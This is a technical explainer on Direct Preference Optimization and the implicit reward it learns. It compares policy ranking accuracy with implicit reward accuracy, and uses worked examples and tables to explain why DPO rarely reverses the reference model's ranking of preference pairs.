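# Ranking accuracy of the implicit reward learned by Direct Preference Optimization, and its weak link to generation quality

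## How DPO turns a language model into a reward model

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between pairs of responses. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure developers were then using to align models with what people want. A DPO-trained model generates text like any other language model, but it can also be used to score responses. Comparing it with the model it started from gives a number for any response to any prompt, and the mathematics behind DPO means this number can serve as an estimate of how much people would like the response. Researchers call this number the implicit reward.

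### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

DPO trains on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two responses, and a label recording which response a rater preferred. For example, the prompt might be a Reddit post and the responses two summaries of it. Rafailov and colleagues also used 170,000 dialogues from Anthropic, each ending with two candidate replies from a language model. Raters are often people, though a strong language model can take their place. Comparisons are popular because people often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one.

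Learning from such labels requires an assumption about how they arise. Most of this literature uses the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of a rater preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

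$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred, while a response has a 73% chance of being preferred if its reward is higher by 1, and 88% if it is higher by 2. Raters can therefore disagree without contradicting the model. Because the probability depends only on the difference between rewards, adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences, a property that the derivation of DPO depends on.

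### The two-stage route

RLHF begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers take a model pretrained on a large body of text and train it to imitate good examples of the task, such as human-written summaries. They keep a frozen copy of the result, called the reference model, and measure later changes against it.

Next they train an explicit reward model on the preference pairs. This is a language model with a different output. As an ordinary language model reads a text, it computes at each position a hidden representation, a long list of numbers that encodes the text so far, and a final matrix converts that list into a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). An explicit reward model has a single learned vector $u$ in place of the final matrix. Its score is the inner product of that vector with the hidden representation of the prompt and the complete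 response:

$$r_\phi(x,y) = \langle u, h_{x,y} \rangle$$

Training adjusts $u$ and the network beneath it to maximise the probability of the observed labels under Bradley-Terry. It does this by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$, where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. The difference inside the sigmoid is the reward margin.

The second stage optimises the policy, the usual name for the language model under training, seen as a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring responses more likely. The reward model is accurate only on text resembling what it saw in training, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

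$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the policy favours responses that have low probability under the reference model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence.

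Classic RLHF is hard to tune and takes a lot of computing resources. It must hold four models in memory at once, while DPO needs two, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

### Deriving the DPO loss

The second stage has an exact solution on paper. For a single prompt, the objective is an average over the policy's responses of $r - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation, and the reward can then move inside the logarithm:

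$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator is almost a probability distribution over responses, except that it does not sum to one. Dividing it by its sum, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, repairs that and gives a proper distribution $\pi^*$. The expression then becomes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The policy has no influence on $Z(x)$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions coincide. So the optimal policy is

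$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Rafailov and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1 by default. At that value, if one response's reward is 0.2 higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the ratio under the reference model.

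This formula was already familiar, and it is hard to use directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues read it backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward through the policy that is optimal for it:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The troublesome sum is still there, but it depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. What remains is a formula for human preferences that contains the policy and the reference model and no separate reward. One can therefore fit the policy to the labels directly, just as one would have fitted the reward model, by minimising the DPO loss. If $\rho(y) = \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y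 \mid x)$ is the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

DPO is supervised training on a fixed dataset, with no sampling or reinforcement learning. The gradient pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected response down. Its weight is close to 1 when the model ranks a pair badly wrong and close to 0 when it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model's text degenerate.

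### The implicit reward

The quantity that DPO fits in place of an explicit score is

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

A response has a positive implicit reward if it is more probable under the policy than under the reference model, and a negative one if it is less probable. Because a language model computes the probability of a response token by token, the implicit reward adds up how far each token's log-probability has moved from its value under the reference model. An explicit reward model instead computes its score in one step from the hidden representation of the finished response. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, stress that the two differ in little else. One can train both from the same language model, on the same pairs, with the same loss.

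Preference data determine a reward only up to a constant for each prompt. If a reward $r(x,y)$ fits the labels, then $r(x,y) + f(x)$ predicts the same preferences for any function $f$. It also has the same optimal policy, since the factor $e^{f(x)/\beta}$ multiplies both the numerator and $Z(x)$ and cancels. Rafailov and colleagues prove that exactly one of these equivalent rewards has the form of a log-ratio, the one for which $Z(x) = 1$. The log-ratio form is therefore fully general, but its zero point is a convention. Implicit rewards can be compared between answers to the same prompt, but not between answers to different prompts. For example, an implicit reward of 3 for an answer about tax law and 1 for a poem doesn't show that the tax answer is better written.

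Any language model has an implicit reward relative to a suitable reference model, whether or not it was trained with DPO. Substituting $\hat r$ into the formula for the optimal policy cancels $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and returns $\pi$. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) states this as a lemma that a policy is the KL-regularised optimum of its own implicit reward. Having an implicit reward therefore means little unless it is fitted to human preferences, as DPO training does. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes DPO as keeping reward modelling but using the log-ratio as the reward model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that a policy can still over-optimise an imperfect proxy for human judgement. Under DPO, that proxy is part of the policy rather than a separate reward model.

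### Win rate, on-policy and off-policy

A reward scores existing text. Evaluators commonly measure how well a model writes by its win rate, which is how often a judge prefers the model's own responses to those of a fixed baseline. Rafailov and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 compare each model's summaries of Reddit posts with human-written ones. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%.

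Win rates depend on the opponent and the judge. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, report a win rate of only about 10% for a small DPO-trained model, but the opponent was GPT-4, and the same model won 6% of the time before DPO. The judge's instructions also affect the result. When Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO summaries with PPO summaries, human raters preferred DPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 47% of the time under a simple prompt and 54% under one that also asked for concision.

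Win rate is an on-policy measure because the model under test generates the responses. On-policy data are sampled from the model being trained or tested, while off-policy data come from another model, a human writer or an earlier version of the same model. RLHF's reinforcement learning stage uses on-policy data, whereas standard DPO uses pairs that exist before training starts. In the original recipe, the reference model generates both responses, so the data match the policy at the first step but become outdated as it changes. Practitioners usually prefer to reuse public datasets, which are off-policy from the start if another model wrote the responses. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that testing how a model ranks the two responses in an existing pair is also off-policy.

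### When the claim holds exactly

The subtitle of the 2023 paper, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", is based on a theorem that every reward that fits the Bradley-Terry framework is, up to a constant for each prompt, the implicit reward of some policy. The proof assumes only that $\beta$ is positive and that the reference model gives every response some probability. The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but training needs to meet much stronger conditions to recover the reward that generated the labels.

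The first condition is that people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test. For any three responses, the log-odds of preferring the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first must sum to zero. Cyclic preferences fail this test, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes such cycles to different qualities dominating different comparisons. Preferences without cycles can also fail. If raters choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, Bradley-Terry requires them to choose A over C 88% of the time. If they choose A over C only 75% of the time, no assignment of rewards fits, and a bigger model does not help. An explicit reward model trained with the same loss has the same limitation, so this condition favors neither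 kind of reward.

There must also be enough data, and training must reach the minimum of the loss. Chen and colleagues note that most preference datasets give only one label per pair, either a single rater's choice or the majority's. A sufficiently flexible model can then keep lowering the loss indefinitely by widening the reward margin between the two responses, even if the population of raters would have split 60 to 40.

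The training pairs must also cover the kinds of response that the policy may come to generate, because the DPO loss includes only responses in the dataset and does not directly constrain the probability of any others. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee reaching the optimal policy. Global coverage means that no policy under consideration gives any response more than a fixed multiple of its probability in the data. For RLHF, covering policies near the reference model is enough, because RLHF computes the KL penalty on the policy's own samples and the penalty rises as the policy drifts. With only partial coverage, DPO can produce a policy whose KL divergence from the reference model is infinite, even though DPO is derived from an objective that penalizes this divergence.

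The last requirement is that the policy can set the probability of each response to each prompt separately. A real network can't do this because it has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then settles on the nearest reward the network can express, and that which reward is nearest depends on how often each kind of pair occurs in the data. In the paper's example, three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the policy starts by giving each a probability of one third. The policy has a single parameter, which can raise the probability of the first response only by lowering that of the second. If most comparisons are between the first and third responses, raters mostly choose the first, so training raises its probability and lowers that of the second, which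 is the best response. The average reward ends up lower than it started, even though the clean labels are unlimited and the starting probabilities are equal.

This does not make the two-stage route better in general. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) prove that RLHF and DPO reach equally good policies given unlimited data, exact optimisation, and a sufficiently flexible reward model and policy. If only the policy is too restricted, RLHF does at least as well as DPO. If only the explicit reward model is too restricted, DPO does at least as well as RLHF. This second case could arise in practice, as they cite an influential pipeline that used a reward model of 6 billion parameters to train a policy of 175 billion.

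Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue for another condition, that the reference model be good enough for the optimal policy to give every preferred response the higher probability. The equivalence does not seem to need this condition. $Z(x)$ cancels regardless of which response is more probable, and Shi and colleagues prove their result without the assumption. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that when the condition fails, RLHF's optimum would likewise make the rejected response more probable. Their observation is better taken as a reminder that implicit reward and probability can rank responses differently.

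A real model trained on a real dataset will not meet all these conditions exactly, so the quality of its implicit reward has to be tested by experiment. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues left open how DPO would generalise to unfamiliar data compared with an explicit reward model. Their first evidence was encouraging. After training on Reddit posts, the DPO model wrote summaries of news articles that won 36% of comparisons with the dataset's own summaries, while PPO's won 26%. This result measures the quality of the model's text, but it does not show how often the implicit reward ranks the preferred response first on pairs outside the training data, or whether a model that ranks such pairs well also writes better text.

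## Two ways to measure whether the model ranks a pair correctly

A DPO-trained model gives any response two scores, its probability and its implicit reward, and either can predict which of two responses a rater preferred. Researchers check these predictions against labelled pairs and report the share that are correct. Many papers call this share "accuracy" whichever score they used, although the two scores can rank the same pair in opposite orders.

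### The two definitions

Policy ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the policy gives the preferred response the higher probability. For a set $D$ of labelled pairs,

$$A_{\text{policy}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\pi(y_w \mid x) \ge \pi(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Chen and colleagues call this measure ranking accuracy. They count an exact tie as correct, but two different responses almost never have exactly the same probability.

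Implicit reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred response has the higher implicit reward:

$$A_{\text{reward}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in D} \Big(\mathbf{1}\big[\hat r(x,y_w) > \hat r(x,y_l)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}\big[\hat r(x,y_w) = \hat r(x,y_l)\big]\Big)$$

Razin and colleagues use this formula, with half credit for ties. Wills and colleagues define the same quantity for a whole population of pairs and call it contextual preference accuracy. Before training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair is a tie. With half credit, the accuracy therefore starts at 50%. The sample training code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives credit only when the preferred response scores strictly higher, so it would log 0% for the same untrained model.

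$\beta$ does not affect a given model's implicit reward accuracy, because it is a positive constant that multiplies both rewards. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark that tests reward models on diverse preferences, omits $\beta$ and scores a response by the sum of its tokens' log-ratios.

Let $\Delta$ be the policy's log-probability for the preferred response minus its log-probability for the rejected one, and let $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ be the same difference under the reference model. The policy ranks the pair correctly if $\Delta > 0$. The implicit reward margin is $\beta(\Delta - \Delta_{\text{ref}})$, so the implicit reward ranks the pair correctly if $\Delta > \Delta_{\text{ref}}$. The two measures disagree whenever $\Delta$ lies between zero and $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$.

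### A pair on which they disagree

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the reference model favours the rejected response:

| | Preferred response | Rejected response | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference model | −120 | −110 | −10 |
| Log-probability after training | −122 | −117 | −5 |
| Change | −2 | −7 | +5 |
| Implicit reward | −0.2 | −0.7 | +0.5 |

The implicit reward ranks the pair correctly, since −0.2 is higher than −0.7, but the policy still ranks it wrongly. The rejected response was about 22,000 ($e^{10}$) times as likely as the chosen one before training, and is still about 148 ($e^5$) times as likely after it. Training has also made both responses less likely, which Wills and colleagues point out is compatible with a correct implicit ranking.

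More training would not necessarily resolve the disagreement. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward margin of 0.5 corresponds to a 62% chance that a rater prefers the first response. If 62% of raters do prefer it, DPO has fitted this pair exactly. The optimal policy reweights the reference model's probabilities, so it can still give the second response a higher probability if the reference model strongly favored that response and raters only mildly prefer the first.

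The policy can also rank a pair correctly when the implicit reward does not. Suppose the reference model's log-probabilities are −110 for the preferred response and −120 for the rejected one, and training moves them to −113 and −118. The implicit rewards are −0.3 and +0.2, so the implicit reward ranks the pair incorrectly. The policy still ranks it correctly, but only because the reference model did. A policy can therefore rank many pairs correctly without learning anything from the preference data.

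Such disagreements are common. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) compared the two rankings for a DPO-trained model on its own training pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses rated by GPT-4. In almost half of the pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly, the model gave the preferred response a lower average log-probability per token than the rejected one.

### What each measure is good for

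Chen and colleagues consider policy ranking accuracy the more important measure in practice because people sample text from the policy, not from its ratio to the reference model. Meng and colleagues similarly object that DPO trains one quantity and generates text with another. A correct log-ratio is not enough to show that preference training has made the model more likely to write preferred responses than rejected ones.

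The argument is limited because the model will practically never write either response in the example word for word, as a log-probability of −117 means a probability of about $10^{-51}$. The order of the two responses is therefore at most a clue to the kinds of text the model favours. Chen and colleagues use ranking accuracy to study what preference training does, and do not recommend it as a measure of a model's quality.

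Implicit reward accuracy is more closely tied to training. The DPO loss on a pair is below $\log 2$, or about 0.69, exactly when the implicit reward ranks the pair correctly. Wills and colleagues use standard results from statistics to show that a predictor which minimises the expected loss also maximises this accuracy. They also show that if the expected loss exceeds its minimum by $\varepsilon$, the accuracy is at most $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ below its maximum. For example, an expected loss within 0.005 of the minimum guarantees an accuracy within 10 percentage points of the maximum. The loss provides no such guarantee for policy ranking accuracy, as the worked example shows.

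It is also the natural measure for anyone who wants to score responses with a DPO-trained model. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin et al., 2024) is a benchmark of preference pairs for testing reward models. For DPO-trained models, it compares the log-ratios of the two responses, so implicit and explicit rewards can appear on one leaderboard.

Computing a log-ratio requires both the trained model and the reference model. *RM-Bench* (2024), another reward model benchmark, sets the reference probability to 1 when the reference model is unavailable. The score then depends only on the policy's probability, so the reported implicit reward accuracy is actually policy ranking accuracy.

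*AgenticGen* (Bu, Song and colleagues, 2026) mixes the two measures in one comparison. It reports that DPO, using preference pairs based on click-through rates, raised accuracy from 50.2% to 57.4% for a model that plans TikTok video advertisements. The first figure comes from ranking responses by their probability under the supervised fine-tuned model, and the second from ranking them by the implicit reward of the DPO-trained model. Training did improve the implicit reward, which would have tied on every pair beforehand. But the comparison does not show whether the DPO-trained model ranks more pairs correctly by probability than the supervised fine-tuned model did.

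### Response length

A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, none of which can be positive. Longer responses therefore tend to have lower probabilities, however good they are. Raters usually prefer longer responses, as Chen and colleagues note, so length tends to lower policy ranking accuracy.

The usual correction is length normalisation, which divides the log-probability by the number of tokens. In the worked example, suppose the preferred response has 150 tokens and the rejected one 100. The averages per token are then −0.80 and −1.10 before training, and −0.81 and −1.17 after. With these averages the policy ranks the pair correctly both times, whereas with the total log-probabilities it ranks the pair wrongly both times.

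Length normalisation can have a large effect on accuracy across a whole dataset. Chen and colleagues report that it raised the accuracy of Llama 2 7B, a model from Meta without preference training, from 23.8% to 44.9% on test pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset of Reddit comments. On a synthetic dataset of instructions and answers, it raised the same model's accuracy from 77.9% to 93.6%.

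Neither version is simply the correct one. Ordinary sampling draws responses according to their full probability, and Chen and colleagues caution that there is no clear way to sample from the normalised version. Normalising therefore weakens their reason for preferring the policy's ranking. Meng and colleagues defend the average as approximately the quantity that guides generation, and cite its use in beam search, which builds several candidate texts in parallel and ranks them. In their own evaluations, however, they sampled responses or chose the most likely token at each step, and neither method ranks whole responses by their average.

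Length affects the implicit reward less, because the log-probabilities under the policy and the reference model both fall as a response grows, and subtracting one from the other cancels much of the fall, but not all of it. For example, if training raises every token's log-probability by 0.01, a response of 300 tokens gains three times as much implicit reward as one of 100 tokens.

### Chance levels and noisy labels

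For pairs, random guessing scores 50% on either measure. When a dataset has more than two responses per prompt, the chance level depends on what counts as correct. UltraFeedback has four responses per prompt, and Chen and colleagues give credit only if the policy puts all four in exactly the right order. Four responses have 24 possible orders, so chance is 1 in 24, or 4.2%, and swapping two neighbouring responses earns no credit. Their scores on this dataset, between 1% and 4%, are therefore poor, but much less poor than they would be for pairs. Razin and colleagues use UltraFeedback as a set of pairs, where chance is 50%.

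Llama 2's accuracy of 23.8% on the Reddit comments is mostly due to length, since length normalisation removes most of the gap to 50%. An accuracy below 50% therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model has learned the opposite of human preferences.

Noisy labels also limit accuracy. Suppose a share $\eta$ of raters prefers the first response in a pair, and the label records one rater's choice. The best strategy is to predict the majority's choice, which matches the label with probability $\max(\eta, 1-\eta)$. Wills and colleagues derive the highest achievable accuracy on a dataset as the average of this probability over its pairs. If raters split 60 to 40 on half of the pairs and 90 to 10 on the other half, the limit is 75%.

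Annotators disagree about some pairs in two older test sets that researchers often use, Anthropic's dialogues and OpenAI's summaries. Lambert and colleagues cite resulting accuracy ceilings of 60 to 70%, so a reward model that scores 65% on such data may be close to the best possible. For their own benchmark, they chose pairs with a verifiable reason for the preference, such as a bug in one of two programs, so that a good reward model could in principle score 100%.

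The way a dataset combines votes changes the limit on accuracy, even when the responses and the raters stay the same. Suppose 73% of raters prefer the first response in every pair. Labels from one rater limit accuracy to 73%, majority votes among three raters raise the limit to 82%, and keeping only the pairs on which all three agree raises it to 95%. Bu and colleagues applied this filter to the human-labelled data for a separate model that judges video quality. The filter gives a cleaner training signal but makes the test easier, so scores on filtered and unfiltered pairs are not comparable.

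### The size of the margin

Both accuracies depend only on which response scores higher. In the worked example, training halved the gap in log-probability between the two responses, but the policy still ranks the pair incorrectly, so its ranking accuracy did not change. Implicit reward accuracy has the opposite weakness because it starts from a tie, so the smallest change in the right direction makes the pair count as correct.

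Two models with the same accuracy can therefore have very different losses. For example, one model might have a reward margin of +2 on 70% of pairs and −0.1 on the rest, while another has +0.1 on 70% and −2 on the rest. Both have an implicit reward accuracy of 70%, but the first has an average DPO loss of 0.31 and the second 1.09, which is worse than the 0.69 of a model that has learned nothing and gives every pair even odds.

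Reporting the loss or the distribution of margins alongside the accuracy would show this difference. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also includes a calibration check for reward models. The check groups pairs by $\sigma$ of the margin, which is the predicted probability that the first response wins, and compares this probability with how often that response wins in each group. A model that predicts 90% for pairs where the first response wins 70% of the time fails the check even if its accuracy looks good.

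### Losses without a reference model

The two measures come apart because the implicit reward subtracts the reference model's log-probability. Some later training methods drop the reference model, and the best known of these is SimPO. Its reward is the length-normalised log-probability of the response:

$$r_{\text{SimPO}}(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|} \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens. Meng and colleagues put this reward into the Bradley-Terry loss and subtract a target margin $\gamma$ from the difference between the two rewards, which trains the model to increase that difference on pairs it already ranks correctly. Neither $\beta$ nor $\gamma$ affects which of two responses has the higher reward. SimPO's reward accuracy therefore equals its length-normalised policy ranking accuracy, which eliminates the disagreement that affected almost half of DPO's correctly ranked pairs.

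*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) also credits SimPO with making the reward rank responses in the same order as their likelihood at generation time, which DPO often fails to do. This is true of likelihood per token but not of the probability of a whole response. In the worked example, with the token counts assumed above and a $\beta$ of 2, the SimPO reward is −1.63 for the chosen response and −2.34 for the rejected one. The reward ranks the pair correctly, but the full rejected response is still 148 times as probable as the full chosen one.

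Other reference-free losses can match the unnormalised measure instead. CPO (contrastive preference optimization) uses the summed log-probability as its reward, so its reward accuracy is the same as ordinary policy ranking accuracy. Dropping the reference model has the same effect on the ranking as using one that gives every response equal probability, because $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ is then zero.

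Length normalisation also matters for training. If the reward is a plain sum and the preferred response is longer, the loss pushes the model to raise the probability of long sequences to compensate for their extra tokens. When Meng and colleagues removed normalisation from SimPO, the model produced long, repetitive text. That model's rank correlation between response length and average log-probability was 0.82, compared with 0.34 for normal SimPO and 0.59 for DPO. These results fit their view that DPO's log-ratio only partly corrects for length.

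SimPO has a higher reported reward accuracy than DPO on held-out pairs, but the two figures measure different quantities. SimPO's reward includes whatever ranking ability the model had before preference training, whereas DPO's implicit reward subtracts it. The result shows that SimPO's training score agrees better with the labels, but not how much of that agreement came from the preference data.

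### Which studies use which measure

| Study | Its term | What it compares for a DPO-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Ranking accuracy | Probability under the policy, with and without length normalisation |
| Lambert and colleagues | Accuracy | Implicit reward |
| Lin and colleagues | Accuracy | Implicit reward |
| Razin and colleagues | Accuracy | Implicit reward |
| Wills and colleagues | Contextual preference accuracy | Implicit reward |
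| Meng and colleagues | Reward accuracy | Implicit reward (for SimPO, average log-probability) |
| *RM-Bench* | Accuracy | Implicit reward, or probability if the reference model is missing |

Figures below 60% and above 70% can therefore both be correct, even for the same model. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Tülu 2, an open model trained with DPO, Chen and colleagues report a policy ranking accuracy of 42% on a set of human-labelled pairs, or 53% with length normalisation. Lambert and colleagues report an overall score of 71.7% for its implicit reward. The gap reflects different test pairs as well as different measures. On older preference datasets, the same implicit reward scored 47.7%.

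## Why DPO seldom corrects the order it starts with

Tülu 2's policy ranking accuracy of 42% is typical. Chen and colleagues measured this accuracy for a range of open models on six preference datasets, and most of the preference-tuned models scored below 60% on the commonly used ones. For two DPO-trained models, Tülu 2 and Hugging Face's Zephyr, they also tested the supervised fine-tuned version of the same model, which shows how much DPO changed:

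| Test pairs | Zephyr 7B before DPO | Zephyr 7B after DPO | Tülu 2 7B before DPO | Tülu 2 7B after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's dialogues | 46.2% | 46.5% | 46.7% | 46.1% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 23.5% | 23.4% | 23.4% | 23.4% |
| AlpacaFarm | 41.5% | 42.1% | 41.9% | 42.1% |
| AlpacaFarm, length-normalised | 54.5% | 54.3% | 53.2% | 53.4% |
| Synthetic instructions | 78.9% | 79.6% | 77.8% | 77.7% |

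No figure in the table changed by more than 0.7 percentage points. Both models do well on the synthetic pairs, but they already did before DPO. Models trained with RLHF do no better. Llama 2 Chat and Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 7B both score about 40% on AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions, each with two answers and the votes of four people.

Supervised fine-tuning before DPO doesn't correct the order either. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned several pretrained models on only the preferred responses, and the models' ranking accuracy did not rise significantly. The researchers do not find this surprising, because such training never shows the model which responses are worse.

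### Few pairs change order during training

The totals could stay stable even if many pairs changed order in both directions, and the released models may never have trained on pairs like those in the test. Chen and colleagues therefore ran DPO themselves on Anthropic's dialogues and followed 1,000 of the training pairs, sorting them by whether the reference model and the current policy each ranked them correctly. The main run trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, for five passes through the data.

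The loss fell steadily and the reward margins grew, but few pairs changed order. When validation loss (the loss on held-out pairs) was lowest, the policy had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs the reference model ranked incorrectly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after that point, when the model was already overfitting. Most of the fall in loss came from pairs the policy already ranked correctly, where DPO widened the margin further.

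GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B behaved the same way, and each of the three models was trained three times with different random seeds. All nine runs used the same dataset, so the 10% figure may not apply to other datasets. Unfamiliar data cannot explain the result, though, because these are the pairs the model trained on.

### What it takes to change the order

The reason lies in the DPO loss. Let $c$ be the reference model's log-probability for the rejected response minus its log-probability for the preferred one, so that a positive $c$ means the reference model has the pair in the wrong order. In the notation of the previous section, $c = -\Delta_{\text{ref}}$, and the loss on the pair is

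$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(\beta(\Delta + c)\big)$$

Before training, $\Delta = -c$, so the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693, on every pair, however wrong the reference model is. The policy has the right order once $\Delta$ reaches zero, which is when the quantity inside the sigmoid reaches $\beta c$. Since the loss falls as that quantity rises,

$$\pi(y_w \mid x) \ge \pi(y_l \mid x) \quad \text{exactly when} \quad \ell \le -\log \sigma(\beta c)$$

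With $\beta = 0.1$ and $c = 10$, as in the earlier example, the loss must fall from 0.693 to 0.313 before the order changes. If the reference model instead favours the preferred response by the same amount ($c = -10$), the threshold is 1.313, so the policy starts with the right order and keeps it unless the loss nearly doubles. A loss of 0.5 on a pair is thus weak evidence about the policy's order, which is right if $c$ is below about 4.3 and wrong otherwise.

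In long responses, small differences per token add up to large values of $c$. Chen and colleagues looked at individual dialogues and found that the hardest pairs to correct were substantially longer than the easy ones.

Their second result concerns a policy that has minimised the loss perfectly, on data that record the true share of raters who prefer each response. The optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so the ratio between two responses changes by a factor of $e^{(r_w - r_l)/\beta}$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if a share $\alpha$ of raters prefers $y_w$, then $e^{r_w - r_l} = \alpha/(1-\alpha)$. Putting the two together gives

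$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and $c = 10$ again, if 70% of raters prefer $y_w$, perfect training adds 8.5 to the difference in log-probability. This is less than the deficit of 10, so the rejected response remains 4.6 times as likely as the preferred one. If 75% prefer it, perfect training adds 11.0, and the preferred response becomes 2.7 times as likely. The order changes when $\alpha$ exceeds $\sigma(\beta c)$, which here is 73%.

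The same number, $\sigma(\beta c)$, therefore determines both how low the loss must go and how many raters must agree. For $\beta = 0.1$:

| Reference model's error $c$ | Loss needed to correct the order | Share of raters needed at a perfect optimum | Weight of the pair in the gradient when the order changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.474 | 62% | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.313 | 73% | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.127 | 88% | 0.12 |
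| 30 | 0.049 | 95% | 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 99.3% | 0.007 |

The last column shows why training slows down before it corrects the larger errors. The weight depends on the implicit reward, not the policy's own order, so it starts at 0.5 for every pair and shrinks as the reward margin grows. A pair with $c = 30$ has lost nine tenths of its initial weight by the time its order is about to change. Yang and colleagues give the same shrinking gradient as the reason policies stop improving before they reach the right order.

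A smaller $\beta$ makes correction easier. At $\beta = 0.01$, correcting a pair with $c = 10$ requires a loss of only 0.644 and the support of 52.5% of raters. But a smaller $\beta$ also weakens the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

Some variants of DPO have a harder limit. Identity preference optimization (IPO) replaces the logistic loss with a squared one, which is zero when $\Delta$ exceeds $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ by exactly $1/(2\tau)$, for a preset $\tau$. Chen and colleagues point out that if $c$ is larger than $1/(2\tau)$, a policy with zero loss ranks the pair in the wrong order.

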